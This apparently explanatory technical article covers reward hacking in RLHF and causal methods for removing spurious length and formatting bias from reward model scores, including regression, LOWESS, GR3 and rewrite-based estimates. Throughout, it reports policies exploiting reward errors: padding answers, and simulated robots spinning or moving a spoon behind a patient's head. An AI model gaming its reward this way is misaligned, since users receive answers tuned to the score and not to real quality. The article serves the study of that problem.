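# Causal correction of reward model scores: removing the influence of spurious attributes before a policy is trained

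## How reward models come to score the wrong things, and the causal terms needed to say so

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train large language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some properties of an answer, called spurious attributes, change its score without making it better. Length is the best-studied example, and flattery is another. Causal attributes, such as correctness, do make an answer better. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes the policy towards spurious attributes, so that the score rises while real quality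 stays the same or falls.

Causal correction tries to estimate how much of a score comes from spurious attributes and remove that part, so that the policy trains on the corrected score. It uses tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes a variable's effect on an outcome from mere correlation. A common remedy for length bias was to subtract a fixed penalty for every unit of length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead used answers that the reward model had already scored to estimate how much to subtract. It treated each score as a true reward plus a term that depends only on one measurable characteristic, such as length.

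### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Training usually starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. Developers collect two answers to the same prompt and ask a labeller to pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another replies that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and it is good to check a current source. The labeller preferred the second reply. It gave the right name, but it was also more careful in tone and about thirty words long instead of two, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

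To turn choices into scores, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

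This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The pairs therefore fix no common level for scores across prompts. The loss also does not depend on why an answer was preferred. Liu and colleagues note that, with a fixed set of features, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on feature differences, and a regression cannot easily tell apart two correlated features. If longer answers win more often in the data, a reward model that rewards length fits the data better.

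The policy then trains against the finished score. Simply maximising the score would let the policy drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers maximise

average r − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is normally the model that training started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early large systems. GRPO, a later algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's mean.

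### Why small errors in the score grow

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as their starting point. For a given prompt, the best policy assigns each answer y the probability

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason takes one line of algebra: the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, and that divergence is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to derive DPO, a method that trains the policy on the preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. Actual training only approximates the optimum, but the formula shows which way it pulls.

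Z cancels when one compares two answers:

policy(A) / policy(B) = [reference(A) / reference(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a labeller prefers A. The optimal policy raises those odds to the power 1/β, which for β = 0.1 is the tenth power. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one gets a spurious bonus of 0.2. The predicted share of labellers who prefer it rises from 50% to 55%, a difference that a test of the reward model could easily miss. If the reference policy produced both answers equally often, the optimal policy produces the favoured one about seven times as often as the other. Whether an error is small therefore depends on β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models that rank every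 pair identically can therefore lead to different policies.

Rare answers make the problem worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The rare answer is the least acceptable, but it triggers a spurious component of the reward and so gets the highest score. The score still looks informative over the starting model's answers, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad one rarely appears. But the optimum formula moves probability towards the bad answer. With β = 0.1, a score lead of only 0.32 points would make a 2% answer as likely as a 49% one.

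Accuracy on held-out pairs, the standard check on a reward model, therefore doesn't measure what matters for training. Liu and colleagues write that a score may be accurate on average over the answers people compared, while optimisation concentrates on answers where the error is large. The harmful errors are those that overstate quality. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If the score misjudges the best answers, the policy's win rate may look acceptable near the reference model and then collapse as the policy moves away. If the score correctly ranks a small top share of answers, say 10%, the win rate comes close to the optimum even when the rest of the ranking is wrong. The mismatch between test answers and the answers a trained policy produces also affects corrected scores.

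### The early evidence

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 gave concrete examples of the problem. One used simulated robots, and the other used language models with seven billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards. Both studies are now dated, but they still explain why researchers began to look for causal remedies.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of robot trajectories automatically. They fitted rewards to these labels, trained policies on the fitted rewards, and graded the policies by the true reward. On unseen pairs, the fitted rewards ranked the better trajectory higher 97%, 98% and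 93% of the time in the three tasks respectively. The policies trained on them succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. The fitted rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so weak optimisation does not explain the gap.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher reward, and spinning pushed joint speed far beyond anything in that data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed improved the reaching policy a great deal, but it did not help with feeding, because there the problem was in how the reward used a relevant input. Nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the fitted reward relied on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. As a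 result, the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Higher validation accuracy did not guarantee a better policy either, since some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. The setting differs from RLHF in important ways, with synthetic labels, tiny reward networks, and no penalty in the main experiments for moving away from a reference policy. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty term as well.

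Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of RLHF's apparent success was due to answer length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-generated preferences). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the score rose within each bin. They also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks when the answer reaches a target length L.

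| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after training on the learned reward (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward reproduced practically all of the gain in win rate. This is most safely read as showing that the evaluation could not distinguish a learned reward from one based only on length, which is a narrower claim than "reward models measure length". The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour long answers too. Length alone also did not explain the gain. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons,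 and dropping the KL penalty from the length-only training cut its win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

The preference data only slightly favored longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56%, 60% and 63% of the labels in the three datasets. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the learned score correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Balancing the datasets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, the correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. On Stack, accuracy also dropped, but the policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers and beat the standard policy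 in 57% of comparisons.

Length bias has persisted, though it no longer always favours longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It paired each wrong answer with a concise version of a correct answer (171 words on average) and with a verbose version (477 words). An unbiased model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did. An older model favoured verbosity, while several newer ones, trained on data curated against that preference, penalised it and sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. A fixed length penalty would make these newer models worse.

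### Causal terms, with answer length as the example

A correlation of 0.72 between length and score does not measure how the score would change if only the length changed. Causal inference has terms to distinguish the correlation from this effect.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which disconnects it from whatever normally determines it. An editor who stretches every answer to 300 words, whatever the question, intervenes on length, while a researcher who only selects answers that already have 300 words does not. The editor's intervention is usually written do(length = 300).

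The *average treatment effect* is the mean change in the score when an intervention changes one attribute while the prompt and other background conditions stay fixed. Anything the attribute itself affects may also change. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) writes the effect for text as E[Y; do(T = 1)] − E[Y; do(T = 0)], where Y is the outcome and T is the attribute. If the 300-word versions of a thousand answers score 0.2 higher on average than the 100-word versions, the effect of that change in length is 0.2.

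A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them correlate. The type of question is a likely confounder for length. Requests for instructions tend to get long answers. A reward model's training sets no common baseline for scores across prompts, so the model may also score all answers to these requests higher. Length and score would then rise together in a pooled dataset even if the reward model ignored length.

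*Backdoor adjustment* removes this correlation by averaging over the overall distribution of the confounder. In the notation of *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023), the formula is

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(z) p(y | x, z), summed over the values z of the confounder

Suppose that requests for instructions and factual questions are equally common. Long answers to requests for instructions score 2.0 and short ones 1.8, while long answers to factual questions score 1.2 and short ones 1.0. If 80% of the long answers respond to requests for instructions and 80% of the short ones to factual questions, long answers average 1.84 and short ones 1.16, a raw gap of 0.68. Comparing long and short answers within each type, and weighting each type by its overall share of one half, gives a gap of 0.2. The other 0.48, more than two thirds of the raw gap, arises because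 long answers respond mostly to the type of prompt whose answers score higher.

*Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) lists the three assumptions behind the formula. Ignorability requires that, within each type of question, nothing else affects both length and score. Positivity requires that every type of question has answers of every length, which is doubtful for yes-or-no questions. Consistency requires that an answer that already has a given length gets the same score as it would if an editor had set that length. This assumption may fail because an editor can lengthen a text by repeating a sentence or by adding an example, and a reward model may score the two differently. Text also has many potential confounders, and the number of terms in the formula's sum grows exponentially with the number of confounders.

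A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. A longer answer has room for more worked steps, and if the steps raise the score, they mediate part of the effect of length. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect that remains when the mediator is held at a fixed value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as CDE(m) = E{Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)}, where m is the fixed value. To measure it for length, one could compare a 300-word answer with a 100-word answer that contains the same five worked steps. Pearl (2013) stresses in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that outside linear systems the result depends on the value chosen, so padding may have one effect on an answer with five steps and another on an answer with one. In Pearl's example of a discrimination case, the court asks whether sex or race directly influenced the hiring decision, apart from any influence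 through qualifications. Someone correcting a reward model for length likewise wants to know whether length raises the score when the content is unchanged.

Confounders and mediators are easy to confuse. If a writer plans five steps and so writes a longer answer, the amount of content comes before length and confounds its effect. If the extra steps come only with the extra length, content is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect that the average treatment effect should include. The data could be the same in both cases, so whether to adjust for content depends on how we think the answers were produced.

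*Counterfactual invariance* is the strictest of these notions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor f invariant to an attribute Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. For length, this means that the 100-word and 300-word versions of one answer, a counterfactual pair, get the same score. An average treatment effect of zero does not guarantee invariance. If a reward model adds 0.2 to the scores of half of the lengthened answers and subtracts 0.2 from the other half, length has no average effect, but a policy could still learn to pad the kinds of answers that score higher when lengthened.

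Ordinary data never contain both versions of a text, so nobody can check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy, which depend on the causal structure. If a confounder links the attribute to the label and the text influences the label, predictions should be independent of the attribute. If the label influences the text, predictions should be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. Imposing the wrong condition can discard useful information without making the predictor invariant.

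### Two answers and one correction

Suppose a reward model scores answers as quality + 0.3 × length, with length in hundreds of words. Answer A has quality 1.0 and is 300 words long, while answer B has quality 1.4 and is 100 words long.

| | Quality | Length | Score | Score minus 0.3 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 1.4 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A scores 0.2 higher than B, although B is better. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy is exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7, times as likely to produce A as B. Subtracting 0.3 × length from each score puts B ahead by 0.4, and the optimal policy is then exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, times as likely to produce B as A.

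The correction works so well because the example supplies two facts that no real reward model comes with. The first is that length has no value of its own. Veitch and colleagues mention an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. When length adds value in this way, subtracting its whole contribution also removes some quality from the score. Preference data may not show whether length has this kind of value. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different rewards fit the same comparisons, and that under some of them a spurious attribute is indistinguishable from a relevant one.

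The example also took the coefficient as given. With an estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.3, A would still have won. An estimate of 0.5 also causes an error, which shows up when we add a third answer, C, with quality 1.6 and a length of 300 words. C is better than B, and with the right correction the policy favours C by about 7 to 1. Subtracting 0.5 × length instead leaves C with 1.0 and B with 1.2, so the policy favours B by about 7 to 1. Any correction method therefore has to determine which attributes are spurious and how much they contribute to the score.

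## 2024: estimating a length term and subtracting it

### A fixed price for every character

The simplest correction charges every answer for its length. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a technical report on training a policy in repeated rounds, notes that repeated rounds amplify the growth in answer length that comes with RLHF. It describes a preliminary experiment with a length penalty in the score that selected the training data. Huang and colleagues followed that report when they needed a baseline for their own method, and set the penalty at 0.001 points per character:

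corrected score = score − 0.001 × length in characters

An answer 1,000 characters longer than another therefore loses one point relative to it. The effect of this deduction depends on the reward model, because different models' scores span very different ranges. If two answers to the same prompt typically differ by 0.5 points under one reward model and by 10 points under another, a one-point deduction overturns many of the first model's rankings but hardly any of the second's.

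Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used eight reward models to rank chatbots. The penalty helped in most cases, but it had no effect on one reward model and worsened another's rankings. It also didn't help most of the reward models they derived from DPO-trained policies, whose scores are large log-probability ratios. The penalty's effect also depends on the test data. In RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs for testing reward models, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters. In AlpacaEval, which compares the answers of different chatbots, fewer than 40% do, so the same constant subtracts more.

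Singhal and colleagues scaled the length penalty to the spread of the scores. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ODIN* that the right amount also depends on how strongly score and length vary together, and that this relationship keeps changing during training as the policy's answers change. For their own comparison, they tuned the constant by hand and found that a penalty helped, but less than their proposed method.

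### A separate output for length, and a regression on win rates

That method deals with length during reward model training. Chen and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, a quality score and a length score, and fitted their sum to the preference pairs in the usual way. Extra loss terms encouraged the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and discouraged the quality score from doing so. Another term made the two outputs depend on different directions in the model's internal representation. They then trained the policy on the quality score alone.

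The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight student raters also preferred the resulting policies to ordinary ones that wrote answers of similar length. However, the quality score agreed with labellers 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer and only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality score still ranked the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. A score can thus have almost no correlation with length across a mixed batch of answers and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

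Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected an evaluation instead of a reward. AlpacaEval asks a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

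P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(standardised length difference) + instruction term)

The model term captures how good the model is overall, and the instruction term captures how hard each instruction is. The tanh function flattens for large inputs, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions with the length term set to zero. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator between the model and the verdict, so this win rate estimates a controlled direct effect, with the length difference held at zero.

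Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A developer could cheat by cutting short a model's answers to instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and not count them against the model. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues also shrank the length coefficient φ slightly towards zero, so that the regression attributes such losses to the model term first. Every regression in this section has the same weakness, because a fitted length term captures the effects of anything else that varies with length.

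### Fitting the length term from scored answers

The AlpacaEval regression needs to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it responds to. Huang and colleagues wanted a correction that needs nothing except answers and their scores. As a formula, their split of each score into a true reward and a bias is

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(c(x))

where x is a prompt with its answer, r\* is the true reward, c(x) is the characteristic, here length in characters, and b is the bias. Estimating b requires three assumptions.

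The most important is independence. Among pairs whose answers have any two given lengths, the true margins must average zero:

E[r\*(x₁) − r\*(x₂) | c(x₁), c(x₂)] = 0

Huang and colleagues assume that the lengths of two answers alone do not help predict which is better, although a particular long answer may be better or worse than a particular short one. They also assume that there are enough scored answers near every length, and that answers of similar length have a similar bias.

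If independence holds, any systematic relation between length and score must be bias, and a local average is enough to estimate it. Suppose an answer of 1,500 characters scores 2.0 and a rival of 500 characters scores 1.7, while answers of around those lengths average 1.6 and 1.1 respectively. The longer answer then gains an estimated 0.5 points over its rival from length alone. Subtracting this turns its lead of 0.3 into a deficit of 0.2.

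The width of the neighbourhood is difficult to choose. A wide one mixes answers with different biases, while a narrow one may contain too few answers for a reliable average. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer LOWESS, a robust version of locally weighted regression.

1. For each answer, find the scored answers closest to it in length. The neighbourhood contains a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, normally one third, so it widens automatically where answers are sparse.
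2. Give each neighbour the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance to the farthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway out gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way out gets 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line of score on length through the weighted neighbours. The line's value at the answer's own length is the first estimate of the bias.
4. Compute how far each score lies from its estimate, and call the median of these distances s. An answer at distance e gets the additional weight (1 − (e/6s)²)², or zero if e is larger than 6s, so that a few freak scores cannot bend the curve.
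5. Multiply the two weights, fit the lines again, and repeat steps 4 and 5, three times by default. Then subtract the final estimate from each score.

Estimating the length term from the scores removes the main objections to a fixed penalty. If a reward model's scores are twice as spread out, the fitted curve is twice as steep. If a reward model favours short answers, the curve slopes downwards and the correction raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones. The method needs no new labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

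### Results on benchmarks and in training

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The regression alone raised the average score by 2.93 points, and applying the fixed penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11. The extra 0.18 points are hard to attribute to the penalty, because a local straight-line fit absorbs any straight-line penalty subtracted beforehand, so in principle both versions should produce the same corrected scores. A few reward models got worse, by about one point at most. The mean absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty alone lowered it only to 0.209.

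The drop in correlation was largely guaranteed, because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same answers they had used to fit the curve. The gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench and 90% of the time on its hard chat questions, so almost any shift towards shorter answers improves the result. Huang and colleagues report the best average result from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias. Subtracting more than the whole bias should not have helped if length were uninformative on the benchmark.

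A second experiment avoids this problem. Eight reward models with a strong length bias ranked 184 chatbots by their AlpacaEval answers. Huang and colleagues measured gameability, meaning how much a chatbot's win rate varies when it is told to be brief or detailed. Gameability ranged from 12.1% to 37.8% across the reward models with the fixed penalty, and from 9.0% to 11.8% with the regression. The corrected rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as those from Dubois and colleagues' regression, even though the correction used no information about which chatbot wrote each answer.

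Reward models are used to train policies, so the most relevant test of a corrected score is to train a policy on it. Huang and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts, each with five answers that the policy had written before this training. They scored the answers, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for each prompt, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. They did this for two policies and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

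| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original score | Length-controlled win rate, corrected score | Mean answer length in characters, original and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404, 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438, 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365, 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106, 1,780 |

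The gains of roughly 7 to 10 points are large, and they grew fairly steadily as Huang and colleagues subtracted a larger share of the estimated bias, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, the fixed penalty achieved most of the improvement without a regression. It reached 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX, about two points below the regression in each case. Answers from a single policy differ little in length, with about 80% of pairs within 600 characters of each other, so a crude constant does less harm here than in a comparison of different chatbots. The correction and the length-controlled win rate used to evaluate it also share the assumption that length deserves no credit.

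This was also an easy test, because the policy learned only from the answers to which Huang and colleagues had fitted the curve and could not search for new answers on which the curve is wrong. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which it could. The reward came from a critic, a network that estimates how good an answer is, and the runs differed only in how much of a fitted length curve they subtracted from its score. The critic tended to give short answers higher scores, and with no correction the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. As the correction increased, the change in length was −4.2%, then +12.8%, then +33.6% with the whole curve subtracted. Full correction therefore caused a drift about as large as the original, in the opposite direction. No setting produced a substantial gain that lasted.

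The method also works for other countable features. Huang and colleagues counted headings, lists and bold phrases, and correcting for these raised the RewardBench average by 1.86 points. Correcting for formatting and length together raised it by 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 for length alone. They suggest that the two features are correlated, and that the method's distance measure treated both as equally important.

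### When length has some value

The independence assumption matters more than the choice of regression. Suppose that the true value of an answer is content + 0.2 × length, with length in hundreds of words, because a longer answer is somewhat more useful to readers. The reward model exaggerates this advantage:

score = true value + 0.3 × length = content + 0.5 × length

If content is unrelated to length, a regression of score on length gives a slope of 0.5. Bias accounts for only 0.3 of this, but the method subtracts the full 0.5.

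| | Content | Length | True value | Score | Score minus 0.5 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 1.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A is the better answer, and the uncorrected score ranks it first, though by too wide a margin. The corrected score ranks B first. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the optimal policy under the corrected score favours B by about 7 to 1, when it should favour A by the same ratio.

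More data would not help, because the regression already finds the correct slope of score on length. In general, that slope is the sum of the bias, the legitimate value of length, and the slope of content on length, and scores and lengths alone are not enough to separate the three. If writers who have more to say also write more, the content slope is positive and the method subtracts even more. If padded answers tend to have less content, the content slope is negative and may hide part of the bias. With a content slope of −0.2, for example, the regression would find 0.3 and remove exactly the right amount by luck.

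Huang and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail, for example when every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible, so true quality depends on length. They propose multiplying the estimated bias by a constant γ before subtracting it. In the example above, γ = 0.6 would give the right answer, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But choosing 0.6 requires knowing how much of the slope is legitimate, which the correction was supposed to determine.

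A second problem is that the regression pools answers to all prompts. In the earlier example with two types of question, it would subtract the pooled gap of 0.68 instead of the 0.2 within each type, leaving long answers 0.48 behind short ones of the same type. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so the policy would learn from this new bias. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Fein and colleagues found that the regression reduced the mean pooled correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models, while Lamparth and colleagues report that the mean correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on one set of prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on another. Crude corrections for length can also do harm when a reward model is trained. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reweighting the training data by length alone gained 30 points on hard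 test cases but lost 41 on easy ones.

### Later variants: normalising by prompt, partialling out and rescaling

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, deal with the pooling problem by comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt. They let the reference policy answer each prompt several times and record the mean and standard deviation of the lengths and scores. They then express the length and score of every new answer in standard deviations from the mean for its prompt, and regress one on the other. With k as the fitted slope, the correction is

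corrected score = score − k × (length − mean length) / (SD of length) × (SD of score)

Suppose k is 0.5 and the reference answers to a prompt average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50 words for length and 0.4 points for score. A 300-word answer is two standard deviations longer than average, so it loses 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the reference answers to another prompt average 300 words, a 300-word answer to it loses nothing, so answers are no longer penalized for being long when the prompt requires it.

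Matrenok and colleagues fit one slope, k, to all the answers of a given trained model. The slope therefore does not vary by prompt, but it can differ between models, so two models can receive different penalties for the same extra length. They used the corrected score to choose between versions of a model and to report results, but did not train on it. By construction, the correction removes any linear relation between normalised length and score, so it would also remove the legitimate 0.2 in the example above.

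Another concern about the procedure of Huang and colleagues is that it turns corrected scores into pairs for DPO, which may let length bias return. Matrenok and colleagues trained policies on a reward model designed to resist length bias. Two methods that used its scores directly produced policies with little sign of the bias. DPO and a related method, which used the same scores only to decide which answer in a pair was better, produced policies with a clear length bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that reducing scores to binary preferences discards the information that had limited the bias.

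Double machine learning is a more general adjustment for cases with many possible confounders. To estimate the effect of length, one predicts both the score and length from the confounders, then regresses the unexplained part of the score on the unexplained part of length. This is called partialling out. The prediction models can be of any kind, and fitting them on separate data keeps their errors from distorting the estimate. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, tested the technique on synthetic data with a true effect of 0.5. An ordinary regression was off by about 0.31 regardless of sample size, while double machine learning was off by less than 0.002.

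Fokoué also simulated a reward model. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers longer and richer in content. People's preferences depend only on content, but the reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of content. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length helps predict content that the noisy measure misses. A policy could then raise its reward by padding its answers. Fokoué partials length out of both the content measure and the preferences, and reports a length weight of about zero.

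That zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because partialling length out of the other variables estimates the weight of content and leaves no length weight to estimate. To estimate the effect of length, one would partial the content measure out of length and preferences. In a linear simulation like this, the result would necessarily be about 0.53 again, since the content measure is as noisy as before. Double machine learning adjusts only for observed confounders, and the important one here, actual content, is hidden. The simulation also sets the true value of length to zero, so it does not address the case in which some of the length effect is legitimate.

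Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give up subtraction altogether. They argue that any added length term gives the policy a second goal, which it can pursue without doing the task any better. In their experiments with subtracted penalties, answers rapidly became shorter and task performance fell at every penalty strength they tried. Their method, GR3, multiplies the reward instead:

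rescaled reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / mean length in the group)

The group is the set of answers that GRPO samples for one prompt, so the average length that answers are compared with depends on the prompt and the current policy. With α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, an answer of average length with a reward of 0.9 ends up with 0.68, and one twice as long with 0.54, a difference of 0.14. For answers with a reward of 0.1, the difference is only 0.015, so a policy gains little from making bad answers shorter. They looked for the largest α at which an answer with the group's best reward and average length would almost never have a rescaled reward below the group's mean.

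This protection is only partial, because GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If all answers in a group have the same reward before rescaling, the division cancels the size of that reward, whether it is 0.9 or 0.1, and length alone determines which answers the policy is trained to imitate. The exception is a reward of exactly zero, since all rescaled rewards are then zero too.

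The training results are still strong. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a learned reward model and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR3 raised the score to 92.8 and kept answers at nearly their original length, 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 and lengthened its answers from 737 to 1,993 tokens. GR3 raised the score from 40.1 to 44.1, with answers of 859 tokens.

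GR3 favors shorter answers without estimating any bias, so it does this whether the reward model scores long answers too high, correctly or too low. Two equally long answers to the same prompt lose the same fraction of their reward, even if one needs the length and the other is padded.

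## October 2024 to 2025: measuring an attribute's causal effect by rewriting answers twice

GR3 does not measure how much a reward model overvalues length, and the fitted curves of 2024 mix the effect of length with the effects of whatever else varies with it. An experiment could separate these effects by changing an answer's length, leaving the rest alone, and scoring it again. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure in which a language model rewrites every answer twice. It measures how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute but does not change the scores.

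### Why average scores and single rewrites mislead

Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute in question and 0 if it does not. For length, W = 1 might mean that the answer exceeds some number of characters. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the simplest estimate of the attribute's effect is

naive estimate = mean of R(x, y) over answers with W = 1 − mean of R(x, y) over answers with W = 0

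Suppose a reward model gives every long answer 1 point and every short answer 0, regardless of helpfulness. If 80% of the helpful answers in a dataset are long but only 30% of the unhelpful ones are, the helpful answers average 0.8 and the unhelpful ones 0.3. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect is the difference, 0.5, although its causal effect is zero. A developer relying on this estimate would expect training to make the policy more helpful, but would get longer answers instead. Backdoor adjustment could remove the error, but only for confounders that someone has thought of and measured, whereas rewriting requires naming only the attribute to change.

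Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter and instructed it, for example, to make an answer shorter and change nothing else. If Re(y, w) is the version of y rewritten to have W = w, the single-rewrite estimate for one answer is

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) if it does not

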